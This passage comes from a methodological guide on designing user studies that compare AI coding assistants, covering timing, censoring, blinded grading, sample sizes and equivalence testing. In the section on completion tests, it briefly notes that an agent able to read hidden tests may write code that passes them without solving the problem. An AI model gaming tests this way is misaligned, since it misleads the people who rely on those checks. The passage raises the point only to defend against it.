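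If four participants assigned to tool B switched to another tool, keeping them in the analysis counts the other tool's results as tool B's, but excluding them may remove people who got stuck with tool B. If the recordings show that they switched because they were stuck, researchers could count them as failures with tool B, provided they set that rule before the study. Otherwise, researchers should report the results with and without these participants, along with how many people assigned to each tool broke the rules.

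## Measuring success

Researchers could measure success by counting correct programs, minutes, bugs or satisfied users, and these measures often disagree. In their systematic review, Wittig and colleagues counted 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes across 45 papers. A typical paper used about five of them.

### What existing studies measure

Of the 45 papers, 27 set out to study productivity and 18 covered related outcomes, such as satisfaction. Time was the most common category, but the figures came from participants' impressions as often as from measurements. Some researchers timed participants directly, while others asked them to estimate a percentage or to agree or disagree with a statement about speed. These results can show whether work got faster or slower, but readers usually can't compare the size of the effects across papers.

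The productivity papers discussed 44 confounding variables in total, but 21 of these came from a single paper, on METR's 2025 trial, and the median paper discussed only one. The most common, developer experience, appeared in only six papers.

Results were also more often positive when researchers asked participants for their views than when they took objective measurements. Wittig and colleagues classed 71% of 90 perceived results as positive and 7% as negative, compared with 55% and 14% of 77 objective results. Survey wording may explain part of this difference. Someone who disagrees with "the tool makes me more productive" may have noticed no change or may have become slower, so researchers can't tell from the answer whether the tool did harm.

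The reviewers call this analysis exploratory because some papers supplied several results, which are not independent of one another. METR's 2025 trial is stronger evidence that perceived and measured speed can differ, since the same developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Researchers should therefore report perceived and measured results separately.

### Completion

The simplest measure of success is the share of participants whose program passes a set of tests. Researchers write the tests in advance and run them on every submission. They should normally keep the tests hidden, because an agent that can read them may write code that passes without solving the general problem. Tests also miss anything the researchers did not think to check.

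Under pass-or-fail scoring, a program with one small fault gets the same score as an empty file. Researchers can give partial credit with a rubric, a list of requirements that a grader checks one by one. Balepur and colleagues used 15 rules to score the web game in their study of 54 students. One rule required each player to place exactly two symbols per turn, and another required the page to be centred.

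A rubric gives hidden extra weight to features that affect several of its rules. In that study, a game that could not detect a win was bound to fail at least five of the 15 rules, while an off-centre page failed two. This effectively made win detection worth more than twice as much as centring. That seems sensible for a game, but a different list of rules would have given different scores.

The choice between pass-or-fail scoring and partial credit can also change which tool wins. Suppose a program must meet 15 rules. If everyone using tool A meets 14 of them, A scores 93% with partial credit, but nobody has a complete program. If half of tool B's users meet all 15 and the other half meet eight, B scores only 77%, but half its users have a complete program. An employer who needs finished work would prefer B, while one whose staff will finish the programs anyway might prefer A.

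### Time, and people who never finish

To measure time, researchers must decide when the clock starts and stops. It might start when participants open the task or after they have read it. It should stop at the first correct solution rather than the first submission, or a tool that quickly produces wrong answers will look fast. Some participants never reach a correct solution, and their times are called censored because researchers know only that they would have needed longer than the time limit.

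Ignoring censored times, those of people who don't finish within the limit, can reverse a result. In an invented study, seven people use each tool and have 30 minutes. Three of Tool A's users finish, in 8, 10 and 12 minutes, and four run out of time. Tool B's users all finish, in 14, 15, 16, 18, 20, 22 and 24 minutes. Tool A looks faster if the average includes only people who finished (10 minutes against about 18), but Tool B has the lower median across all users (18 minutes against more than 30).

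| Summary | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Average among those who finished | 10 minutes | 18.4 minutes |
| Average, counting unfinished attempts as 30 minutes | 21.4 minutes | 18.4 minutes |
| Median of all seven | More than 30 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Share who finished | 43% | 100% |

The average among finishers makes tool A look almost twice as fast, because it leaves out the four people who did worst with it. Counting each of them as 30 minutes raises tool A's average to 21.4 minutes and puts tool B ahead, but that is still too low an estimate of how long tool A's users need. It averages the time they spent before finishing or reaching the limit, so it depends on the limit. With a 60-minute limit, if the same four people still had not finished, the average would be 38.6 minutes. The median is safer here. Four of tool A's seven users had not finished after 30 minutes, so the median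 must be longer than that, however long those four would have taken.

#### The Kaplan–Meier estimate

The standard method for censored times is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which gives the share of people still working at each moment. Whenever someone finishes, researchers calculate what fraction of the people who were working just before have still not finished. They then multiply together all the fractions up to that point.

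Seven people are working with tool A when the first one finishes at 8 minutes, leaving 6/7 still working. At 10 minutes, 5/6 of those remain, and at 12 minutes, 4/5 of that group remain. Multiplying the three fractions gives 4/7, so an estimated 57% are still working from 12 minutes until the limit. The median is the time at which this share first falls to 50% or less. It is 18 minutes for tool B, but tool A's share doesn't fall that far before the limit.

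Simple counting would give the same answers here, but the method becomes useful when people leave at different times. Suppose the tool B user who would have finished at 18 minutes loses her internet connection at 17. She counts as still working at 14, 15 and 16 minutes, then leaves the calculation as neither a success nor a failure. The estimated share still working is 4/7 after 16 minutes. Three people remain after she leaves, and when one of them finishes at 20 minutes, the estimate falls to 4/7 × 2/3, or 38%. The median completion time is now 20 minutes.

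This method assumes that people who leave early would have done about as well as those who stay. That is reasonable when a network failure ends a session, but not when someone gives up because the tool keeps breaking her code. Researchers should count anyone who gives up as still unfinished at the time limit, even if she left after 11 minutes.

#### A trial with unfinished tasks

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) gave 52 programmers 35 minutes to complete two tasks. Half of the programmers had an AI chat assistant. All 26 people with AI completed the second task, but four of the 26 without it did not, so their completion times were censored. The AI group was about two minutes faster on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.391).

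If researchers record unfinished attempts as 35 minutes, they understate the time the slower group needed. If four people in a group of 26 each needed another 10 minutes, the group's true average would be about 1.5 minutes higher, which is large compared with a two-minute gap. In an earlier pilot, 60% of those without AI finished, compared with 90% of those with it. Recordings showed that several were stuck on basic Python syntax, which the trial was not meant to test, so Shen and Tamkin added hints. The hints made the times more complete and the comparison more relevant to their question.

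### Code quality and blinded grading

Tests and rubrics of required features don't show whether a program is well organised or easy to read. Researchers can ask experienced programmers to grade these qualities. A grader who admires one of the tools may be more generous to its users, even without meaning to. To reduce this bias, researchers can use blinded grading, in which graders don't know which tool was used to produce each program.

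1. Give every program a random number, and remove names, commit messages and configuration files that reveal the tool.
2. Apply the same automatic formatting to all the code.
3. Mix the programs from both tools in random order, so that graders do not become stricter or more tired during one tool's batch.
4. Have at least two people grade each program separately, using written criteria.
5. Ask the graders afterwards to guess which tool was involved.

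The final step is to check whether the blinding worked by asking each grader to guess which tool was used for each program. With two tools and 40 programs, a grader would typically get about 20 right by luck, and would get 26 or more right only about 4% of the time. A grader who gets 35 right has evidently recognised the tools.

The code itself can reveal which tool a participant used. In the study by Balepur and colleagues, agent users' JavaScript files averaged 125 lines, with comments on 13% of lines, while chatbot users' files averaged 83 lines, with comments on 7%. Deleting the comments to hide the tool would affect how easy the code is to read, so graders would no longer be judging the code participants wrote. It is better to leave the comments in and report how often graders guessed the tool correctly.

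Agreement between graders also needs checking. If nearly every program meets a requirement, two people who tick every box will agree most of the time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

If two graders agree on 90% of items but would agree on 80% by chance, kappa is 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

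A language model can grade many programs cheaply, and the grading is blind unless the code or the prompt reveals which tool was used. Balepur and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to apply their rubric. To check its grading, two of the researchers scored 20 programs and agreed with each other on 98% of the rules. Gemini's kappa with one of them was 0.96. This strongly supports using Gemini to check concrete rules, such as whether clicking an occupied square does nothing, but it doesn't show that Gemini could judge whether code is well designed, where experts disagree more. Researchers should avoid grading with a model that powers only one of the tools, because it may favour code that resembles its own.

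### Later maintenance

A direct way to find out whether code is maintainable is to have someone else change it. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) did this in *Echoes of AI*, an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, 76 participants added a feature to a Java web application for finding recipes, about half of them with AI assistance. In the second phase, 75 new participants each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI.

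| Outcome in the second phase | Code written with AI (40 people) | Code written without AI (35 people) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median completion time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | 0.56 |
| Average CodeHealth score (1–10) | 8.49 | 8.44 | 0.24 |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |
| Average perceived productivity (1–5) | 3.95 | 4.06 | 0.37 |

CodeHealth is an automatic score that falls when a file contains patterns known to make code hard to follow, such as deeply nested conditions. Test coverage is the share of a program's lines that its tests run. None of the four differences was statistically significant.

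The 95% interval for the difference in median times ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with the AI-assisted code. A substantial effect in either direction therefore remains possible, and the result doesn't show that the two kinds of code were equally maintainable. Borg and colleagues had planned for 128 people in the second phase but had 75, which gave them only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

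The completion times were also imprecise. Participants worked remotely, and 73 of the 151 did not finish in one sitting, which made the automatic timestamps unreliable. The researchers asked these people and a few others to estimate their times to the nearest half hour, and excluded 11 completion times of more than 16 hours. Of the 225 people assigned to the second phase, 150 never submitted a working solution, so their times are missing. If more people gave up on one kind of code, the medians would not show it.

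The experiment also shows that an automatic score can miss part of what it is meant to measure. One participant in the first phase used AI to add 10,788 lines, about 90% of which were comments, tests and a large styling library, and received the second-highest CodeHealth score. The score is an average across files, so adding many tidy files raises it, even though a larger codebase usually takes more work to maintain. CodeHealth is a product of CodeScene, the lead researcher's employer.

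To compare two assistants, researchers could use the same two-phase design, with new developers inheriting code from users of tool A or tool B. They would have to decide whether the new developers may use AI. Forbidding it tests how well people can follow the code, but many real maintainers will have an assistant, which might remove or enlarge any difference between A and B. The first phase needs random assignment too. Borg and colleagues mostly let people work as they preferred, so the 30.7% shorter median time with AI in that phase could partly reflect which developers chose to use it.

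### Understanding

An assistant may help people produce code they cannot explain or repair. Researchers can measure understanding by quizzing participants, asking them to explain their code, or having them change it later without the assistant. A quiz is quick to score, but the result depends heavily on the questions chosen.

#### Learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin studied how people learn. Their participants used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. They did a warm-up without AI, then the two tasks, and then a 14-question quiz without AI. The chat assistant used OpenAI's GPT-4o and could write complete solutions on request.

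Anthropic's summary reports average quiz scores of 50% with AI and 67% without, but the paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.01) and was largest on debugging questions. The group without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them on their own, which probably helped them learn.

The researchers also sorted the AI users by how they worked. Four people who left all the coding to the assistant were the fastest, at 19.5 minutes, but averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and people chose how to work, so the better scorers may have been more curious or more able. Still, the pattern suggests that two assistants with the same model could have different effects on learning if one encourages questions.

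The researchers piloted the quiz several times. On the first recruitment platform, 35% of the people who were meant to work without AI used it anyway, and 25% still did after a stricter warning. The researchers moved to a platform where they could record screens, and saw participants scrolling between quiz questions to find answers in the wording of other questions. Splitting the quiz across several pages reduced this. They also cut the number of tasks from five to two, because people with AI completed more tasks and so met more of the concepts in the quiz.

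#### Understanding one's own code

Balepur and colleagues tested whether students understood the program they had just submitted. A language model generated questions from each student's code, and the researchers checked samples for errors. Students answered four kinds of question.

| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two equivalent snippets is in your program? | 59% | 96% |
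| Which of these functions and elements are in it? | 70% | 79% |
| What is this part of your code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% |

When asked to recognise a code snippet, agent users did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. They were hardly any worse than other participants at predicting the effect of a change, although the researchers say those questions may have been too easy. A quiz with only one of these question types would have suggested either that agents severely harm understanding or that they have no effect on it. Predicting the effect of a change probably matters more to an employer than recognising a snippet, so the overall score may exaggerate the practical harm.

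Warning people about a quiz also affects the result. Anthropic reports that participants in its trial knew a quiz would follow, whereas only 16% of the students in Balepur and colleagues' study expected to extend their code later. An unannounced test is closer to ordinary work, where few people study their code to prepare for questions about it.

### Workload

Two tools may lead to the same result while one leaves people exhausted. Researchers usually measure this difference in workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that people fill in straight after a task. They rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration on six 21-point scales. Many researchers then average the six ratings into a "raw" score.

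Averaging the six NASA-TLX workload ratings can hide important differences between tools. Suppose people rate tool A at 14 for mental demand and 4 for frustration, and tool B at 8 and 10. If the other four ratings are the same, the tools get the same average, even though people found A more mentally demanding and B more frustrating. Physical demand barely varies between coding assistants, so including it in the average also makes any difference smaller. Researchers should report all six ratings as well as the average.

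Workload measured in a study can also differ from workload on the job. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI*, Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and Arnrich (2026) had 22 employees of the software company SAP do short set tasks in supervised sessions and rate their workload on the NASA-TLX after each one. Workload was lower when they used only Copilot's code suggestions or only its chat than when they didn't use Copilot, but it was not significantly lower when they used both on the same task.

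Between the sessions, the same people logged 445 tasks from their normal work, about 27% of them with AI. This time they reported higher cognitive load on the tasks with AI, and also felt more productive. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues suggest that switching between the work and the assistant caused the extra load. But people may turn to AI when a task is hard, in which case the task's difficulty would explain the rating. The two parts of the study also used different questionnaires; the work log had a single seven-point rating.

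The higher workload for combined use may also reflect a difficult task. Participants chose how to use Copilot, and the recordings suggested that they mostly switched between suggestions and chat when the one they tried first did not work. Researchers comparing two assistants can avoid this problem by assigning the tools at random and collecting ratings for every task, including unfinished ones.

### Preference

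Researchers can easily measure preference by asking people which tool they would rather keep. Preference matters because people may stop using a tool they dislike, but it also reflects habit, appearance and expectations. In the study by Balepur and colleagues, chatbot users rated their wish to use the agent for new tasks at 3.9 out of 5, compared with 2.7 for the chatbot, before they had used that agent. Their rating of the agent must have come from experience with other tools or from the description in the survey.

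Participants may also give the answer they think the researchers want, which is known as a demand effect. The risk is greater when the people running the session built one of the tools. Researchers can reduce it by giving the tools neutral names where possible, not saying who made them, and having someone outside the team collect the answers. The survey should allow "no difference" as an answer and use balanced wording, such as a scale from "much slower with this tool" to "much faster".

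Students' ratings of how well they understood their code accounted for about a third of the variation in their comprehension scores, so self-reports are useful alongside a quiz but are a poor substitute for it.

### When measures disagree

In the study by Balepur and colleagues, the ranking of the code-writing agent and the chatbot depends on the outcome measured. Students built the game and answered questions about it. In a second task, they had 20 minutes to add features, such as a reset button, to their own program. Everyone used the chatbot for this task.

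| Outcome | Which group did better? |
|---|---|
| Requirements met in the first task | Agent |
| Time on the first task | Agent |
| Questions about their own code | Chatbot |
| Extending the code without the agent | No clear difference |
| Preference | Agent |

On the extension task, the agent group did an estimated 4 percentage points better, with a 95% interval from 16 points worse to 24 points better. The researchers suggest that two effects cancelled out. Agent users started with a more complete program but understood it less well. Using a model, the researchers estimate that the first effect added about 18 points and the second subtracted about 20.

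When the researchers adjusted for how complete the first program was, the chatbot group did better, but this adjustment may have made the comparison unfair. Random assignment made the two groups comparable at the start, but the tools then affected how complete the programs were. A chatbot user with a complete program had probably worked harder or known more than an agent user with an equally complete one. The unadjusted result better shows who could extend their code after using each tool.

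Which of these rankings matters most depends on what the assistant is for. A company building a prototype it will discard next month has good reason to choose the agent, while a university teaching web programming has good reason to choose the chatbot, regardless of which tool its students prefer.

### Several agents at once

Elapsed time is a reasonable measure when a person works on one task from start to finish, but not when she starts several agents and moves between them. In an invented example, a task takes 25 minutes of constant attention with chat assistant A. With agent B, she spends 5 minutes writing instructions, the agent works alone for 30 minutes, and she spends 5 minutes reviewing the result. The task takes 40 minutes with agent B but needs only 10 minutes of her attention.

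| Measure | Chat assistant A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time for one task | 25 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Elapsed time for three tasks | 75 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Her attention for three tasks | 75 minutes | 30 minutes |

Agent B is slower than Agent A on each task, but a developer using B finishes all three tasks sooner because she can start the second and third agents while the first is working. A laboratory study that gives people one task at a time will find that A is faster. Adding up the elapsed times of B's three tasks would give 120 minutes, even though only 50 minutes passed.

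#### Active attention

Studies can instead count only the minutes a person spends on the task, as Chen and colleagues did when they separated user effort from the agent's working time. Researchers can estimate this from screen recordings and from which window is active. Neither method is exact, since someone looking at an agent's progress messages may be checking them carefully or thinking about something else.

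Total attention also leaves out the effect of interruptions. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) warns that agents may reduce the hours people spend writing code but break up their review and make them switch tasks more often. It proposes recording how often people switch, how long they work without interruption and how long they take to regain their place. In the example above, if she needs 4 extra minutes to remember each task before reviewing it, her total attention rises from 30 to 42 minutes.

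#### Cost

Researchers can compare human and machine effort by converting both to money. If a developer's time costs $1 per minute, a task that takes 25 minutes with assistant A and 10 minutes with assistant B costs $25 and $10 in labor. Usage fees of $0.50 for A and $6 for B bring the totals to $25.50 and $16. B remains cheaper as long as its fees are below $15.50 per task.

The cost per accepted task has to include failures. If reviewers reject half of B's results and the developer has to start again each time, that cost doubles to $32 and A becomes cheaper. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) recommends tracking how often humans correct an agent as well as the cost per task. Prices also change quickly, so researchers should publish the minutes and usage so that readers can recalculate the result with current prices.

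#### Output over a fixed period

Researchers can also measure how much work participants complete in a fixed time. They might give everyone four hours and the same ordered list of tasks, let them run as many agents as they like, and count the tasks whose results pass hidden tests and a blinded review. This design rewards tools that make parallel work easy, and it avoids censored times because everyone works for the full period. The list must be long enough that nobody finishes it. METR's November 2026 experiment used a related design, with eight hours of working time and one open-ended task.

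Studies must measure output by accepted work, because the volume of code is misleading. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes an organisation where AI-written code grew from about four million lines a year to a projected 15 million a month. The organisation could not tell what the extra lines were worth. In the first phase of the maintenance experiment by Borg and colleagues, four participants using AI each added more than 2,000 lines to build a feature, while nobody without AI needed more than 660.

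### One primary outcome, named in advance

Researchers who measure everything in this section will probably find something in favour of each tool. Even if two tools are equally good, testing seven independent outcomes gives a 30% chance of at least one significant difference. Researchers who choose their main result after seeing the data can report that one, often sincerely believing it was the most important all along.

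They should therefore name one primary outcome before the main study starts, ideally in a public registration with a date. "Completion time" is not specific enough, since the invented study with the 30-minute limit gave either tool the win depending on the summary. A full statement specifies:

- what researchers will measure, and when timing starts and stops
- how they will treat people who run out of time, give up or break the rules
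- which summary they will compare, such as the median
- how large a difference would matter in practice.

For that study, the statement might read: "The primary outcome is the median time from opening the task to the first submission that passes all hidden tests. People who give up or have not finished after 30 minutes count as unfinished. A difference of less than three minutes would not affect our choice of tool." With this on record, nobody could present tool A's 10-minute average as the main finding.

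Researchers can name a primary outcome and still measure others. Readers then know which result the researchers designed the study to test, and which are secondary and need confirmation. This addresses the objection that productivity has many sides and a single outcome is too narrow. Wittig and colleagues argue for wider coverage of people's experience, which productivity studies often neglect.

Combining the measures into a single score does not solve the problem either. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* proposes dividing the value of accepted changes by all the resources used to produce them. This is a sensible ideal, but someone has to assign a value to each change, and modestly different values could change which assistant scores highest.

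Setting limits on other goals in advance protects them better. A company might decide to adopt tool B if it reduces median attention per accepted task by at least 10% and lowers the blinded quality score by no more than half a point out of ten. If B reduces attention by 15% but quality falls by a full point, the company keeps tool A, even if everyone enjoyed using B.

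## How many participants and tasks are enough

A study needs enough participants and enough tasks, because people differ in speed and a tool may suit some tasks better than others. A study with hundreds of participants but only two tasks can estimate a tool's effect precisely for those two tasks, but very imprecisely for programming in general.

### Why researchers use the logarithm of time

A few participants usually take far longer than the rest. In the Google trial, 96 engineers worked on the same task, and *How much does AI impact development speed?* reports times from 4.4 to 271.1 minutes. A handful of very slow sessions can outweigh many fast ones in an ordinary average.

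A tool is also more likely to shorten tasks by a fixed percentage than by a fixed number of minutes. A 20% saving is 4 minutes on a 20-minute task and 40 minutes on a 200-minute task. Both savings are the same size in natural logarithms, because log 16 − log 20 and log 160 − log 200 both equal log 0.8, or about −0.223. Researchers convert a difference β in log time back into a percentage by calculating e^β − 1. METR's 2025 trial used this method, and its 19% slowdown corresponds to a β of about 0.17.

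Comparing the logarithms of task times is slightly different from comparing average times. Suppose every task takes 30 minutes with tool A, while with tool B half take 15 minutes and half take 60. The average logarithm is the same for both tools, but the average time is 30 minutes with A and 37.5 with B, and an employer pays for the extra minutes. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* notes that a log difference converts to a ratio of average times only if the noise is unrelated to the condition. Researchers should report average minutes too.

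### A model of completion time

A mixed model separates the effect researchers want to estimate from the variation between people and between tasks. In words:

log time = tool + task + order + person + tool-by-task + noise

In symbols, for person i doing task j in session s:

log T = μ + βx + tⱼ + γₛ + pᵢ + dⱼx + e

Here x is 1 for tool A and 0 for tool B, and μ is the general level of log time.

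| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| βx | Tool: the average difference between A and B |
| tⱼ | Task: how long task j takes compared with other tasks |
| γₛ | Order: practice or tiredness in session s |
| pᵢ | Person: how slow person i is in general |
| dⱼx | Tool-by-task: how far the difference between A and B on task j departs from the average difference |
| e | Noise: everything else, such as a lucky first guess |

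The model treats pᵢ, tⱼ and dⱼ as random draws from wider populations of people and tasks. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues also treated people and tasks as random when they modelled task duration in their Copilot study.

Researchers can easily overlook the tool-by-task term, which accounts for a tool helping more on some tasks than others. Mozannar and colleagues found that assistants saved time on data tasks and changes to existing code, but not on algorithm problems. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, add a term for differences in how much each person benefits. If each person uses each tool only once, researchers can't separate those differences from noise, so they add to the error term e.

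### How many people: an invented example

Suppose researchers want to detect a 20% time saving at the 5% significance level with 80% power, meaning that if the saving is real, 80% of such studies will find a significant difference. Log times vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.6, so someone one standard deviation slower than average takes e^0.6, or about 1.8, times as long. The same person's log times vary between sessions with a standard deviation of 0.5. For now, assume that tool A saves 20% on every task and that the tasks are equally hard.

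The calculation uses the number 2.8, which is 1.96 for the 5% threshold plus 0.84 for 80% power. In a between-subjects study, both kinds of variation obscure the difference between the tools:

people per tool = 2 × 2.8² × (0.6² + 0.5²) ÷ 0.223² ≈ 193

In a within-subjects study, each person's general speed cancels out:

people in all = 2 × 2.8² × 0.5² ÷ 0.223² ≈ 79

The between-subjects study therefore needs 386 people, almost five times as many. Brysbaert and Stevens give similar figures for an effect of 0.3 standard deviations: 175 people per group, or 89 people who each experience both conditions.

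The within-subjects study may need more than 79 people. The invented standard deviations imply a correlation of 0.59 between a person's two log times, but Kitchenham and colleagues found correlations of only about 0.2 to 0.3 in software engineering experiments. With a correlation of 0.25 and the same total variation, the study would need about 145 people.

#### What a small study can detect

With 16 people in a within-subjects design, researchers would reliably detect only savings of about 39% or more. If the true saving were 20%, they would have a 24% chance of a significant result. They would need to observe a saving of at least 29% to reach significance, so any significant result in A's favour would exaggerate its advantage. Brysbaert and Stevens explain that this inflates effects in the literature, because significant results are more likely to be published.

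Researchers shouldn't base their sample size on the effect seen in a small study. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) compares two interfaces with 10 people each. If the true effect is as large as the one observed, a study of that size has only about 47% power, and 80% power would take about 21 people per interface. Detecting a conventional medium effect with 80% power would take about 64 per interface. Twenty-one is enough only if the first estimate was not inflated, so basing the sample size on the smallest difference that would change a decision is safer.

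#### Getting more from each participant

Measuring skill in advance reduces the number of people needed in a between-subjects study. Adjusting for a measure that has a correlation of r with log time removes a fraction r² of the variance in log time. If participants' average on four warm-up tasks had a correlation of 0.38 with log time on the main task, adjusting for it would reduce the number needed from 193 people per tool to about 165. In METR's 2025 trial, developers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with actual times, so adjusting for them would remove over a third of the variance. But those forecasts partly reflected the different sizes of the developers' own issues, so forecasts would probably help less when everyone does the same tasks.

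When a design is too complicated for a formula, researchers can simulate it. They generate artificial data with an assumed effect, analyse the data as planned, repeat this hundreds of times and count how often the result is significant. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), a study of reading code with and without AI, used 500 simulations to estimate that the smallest effect it could detect with 20 participants was a change of about 5.9% in reaction time. That figure doesn't carry over to completion times, which vary much more. Stating the smallest detectable effect is good practice for any study.

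### Tasks are a sample too

So far, A's advantage in the example has been the same on every task. Now suppose it varies across tasks with a standard deviation τ of 0.3 in log time. If A saves 20% on average, it would save about 41% on a task one standard deviation better than average for A, and take 8% longer on a task one standard deviation worse.

If n people each use both tools once, and the researchers draw k tasks at random and use each equally often with both tools, the estimated log difference has this variance:

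variance = 2σ²/n + τ²/k

Here σ is the within-person standard deviation of 0.5. The first part shrinks with more participants, but the second shrinks only with more tasks. The table shows the resulting 95% uncertainty as a factor. A factor of 1.5 means the true ratio of times could plausibly be anywhere from the estimate divided by 1.5 to the estimate multiplied by 1.5.

| People | 2 tasks | 8 tasks | 20 tasks |
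|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.72 | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| 80 | 1.56 | 1.30 | 1.23 |
| 400 | 1.52 | 1.25 | 1.16 |
| Unlimited | 1.52 | 1.23 | 1.14 |

Sixteen people working on eight tasks give a slightly more precise answer than 400 people working on two. With a single task, the factor is at least 1.8, the same as the whole speed-up METR measured on its one script in November 2026.

Detecting a 20% average saving with 80% power now requires at least 15 tasks, however many people take part. With 20 tasks, it requires about 272 people, and with 40 tasks, about 123. Brysbaert and Stevens describe the same pattern in psychology experiments, where no number of participants is enough if there are too few test items.

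#### The uncertainty in τ

The formula treats τ as known, but researchers have to estimate it, and two tasks provide almost no information about how much tasks vary. If they estimated τ as 0.3 from two tasks, a proper 95% interval would use a multiplier of 12.7 instead of 1.96, and the uncertainty factor would grow from 1.5 to about 15. With 20 tasks, the multiplier is 2.09, and the factor grows only from 1.14 to 1.15.

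The formula also assumes a random sample of tasks. If a vendor picks 20 tasks that suit its product, the interval will be narrow and centred on the wrong value.

#### An old mistake in a new field

Psychologists have discussed this problem for decades. In 1973 Herbert Clark criticised language researchers for testing a few words and then drawing conclusions about language in general. Clark called this the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Treating words as fixed means ignoring that different words might have given a different result.

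Counterbalancing prevents one tool from being assigned harder tasks than the other, but one tool's advantage may still be unusually large on the tasks the researchers happened to choose.

Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017) explain in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* that when brain-imaging researchers ignore variation between test items, their p-values apply only to the exact items used. If they generalize to other items, the false positive rate can exceed 50%, and the problem gets worse with more participants or fewer items.

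The same thing happens in the invented tool study. Suppose A and B are equally fast on average across all programming work, and 80 people use them on two tasks. An analysis that ignores τ finds a "significant" difference about 49% of the time. With 400 people, this rises to about 75%, because the study measures the peculiarities of the two tasks more precisely.

Brysbaert and Stevens recommend at least 40 participants and 40 items per condition for experiments on reaction times. Forty half-hour programming tasks would take one participant 20 hours, but Westfall and colleagues point out that researchers can give different people different items. Eighty people who do two tasks each provide 160 sessions, enough to use each of 20 tasks four times with each of two tools. The extra work is in writing, testing and scoring the tasks.

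If a company cares only about two recurring jobs, it can treat them as fixed, since it doesn't need to generalise.

### Comparing several tools

Five tools form ten pairs. If all five are equally good and researchers test every pair at the 5% level, they have nearly a 30% chance of at least one false positive. The Holm correction limits that chance to at most 5%. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

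*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) applied the correction to tests of five programs that imitate users of coding agents. The p-values were 0.001, 0.012, 0.306, 0.314 and 1.00. The first is below 0.05/5, or 0.01, and the second is just below 0.05/4, or 0.0125. The third is far above 0.05/3, so only the first two results count as significant.

A study can rank tools in the wrong order. In the invented example, suppose A is 5% faster than B, and 79 people use both on a total of 20 tasks. B would come out ahead in about 31% of such studies. Researchers can show this uncertainty by repeatedly resampling both the people and the tasks from their data, ranking the tools each time, and reporting the range of ranks each tool receives. If a tool's rank ranges from first to fourth, the study hasn't shown that it is the best, even if it has the best average.

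The kind of data researchers need more of depends on what they are ranking. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) scored 22 automated agent benchmarks from 0 to 1 on how well each would preserve the same ranking under new conditions. Rankings of complete systems scored 0.94 to 0.99, but rankings of the underlying models scored only 0.15 to 0.84, because some models work better with particular agent software. Even infinitely many similar tasks would have added at most about 0.10 to the scores for models.

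These benchmarks had no human users, but the same reasoning applies to user studies. To claim that one model helps people more than another whatever the interface, researchers need to test several interfaces as well as several tasks. Varying the tasks also helps. Hardy and colleagues projected that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a general model ranking from 0.44 to 0.75.

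### When the difference is not significant

Suppose 16 people take exactly as long with A as with B on average. With the standard deviations above, the 95% interval would run from 29% faster with A to 41% slower, and variation between tasks would widen it further. The study would find no significant difference, but that would not show that the tools are equal.

The maintenance experiment by Borg and colleagues was similarly inconclusive. A further analysis of its data estimated that developers were about 13% faster at extending code that habitual AI users had written with AI, but the plausible range ran from 46% faster to 33% slower.

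To support a claim of equality, researchers need an equivalence test. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes the steps:

1. Before the study, set a margin within which a difference would not matter.
2. Calculate the confidence interval for the difference.
3. Claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies inside the margin.

In its example, the margin is 2% either way, and the interval for a lightweight scheduling program's difference in delay from a heavier one runs from −1.1% to +1.4%. The claim holds because the whole interval is within the margin. If the interval had reached +2.5%, the result would have been inconclusive.

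*Replication of "null results"* (2023) explains the usual equivalence test, which consists of two one-sided tests. One tests whether researchers can rule out a difference below the margin's lower limit, and the other tests whether they can rule out a difference above its upper limit. At the 5% level, both tests pass when a 90% confidence interval fits inside the margin, so requiring a 95% interval to fit is slightly stricter. A buyer who only needs to know that a cheaper tool is not much worse can run a non-inferiority test, which uses only one of the two.

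Showing that two tools are equivalent takes a large study. If the tools are truly equal and the margin is 10% either way, the within-subjects study would need about 472 people for 80% power, compared with 79 to detect a 20% saving. If τ is 0.3, it would also need at least 85 tasks. Most small studies that find no clear difference should therefore report an inconclusive result rather than a tie.

### Could simulated users supply more tasks?

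A language model simulating the user could work through hundreds of tasks for far less than it would cost to use human participants. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, suggests building such simulators from recorded sessions. Replaying the recorded messages is not enough, because people react to what the agent does. Users in the collection objected to or corrected the agent's work in nearly half of all turns.

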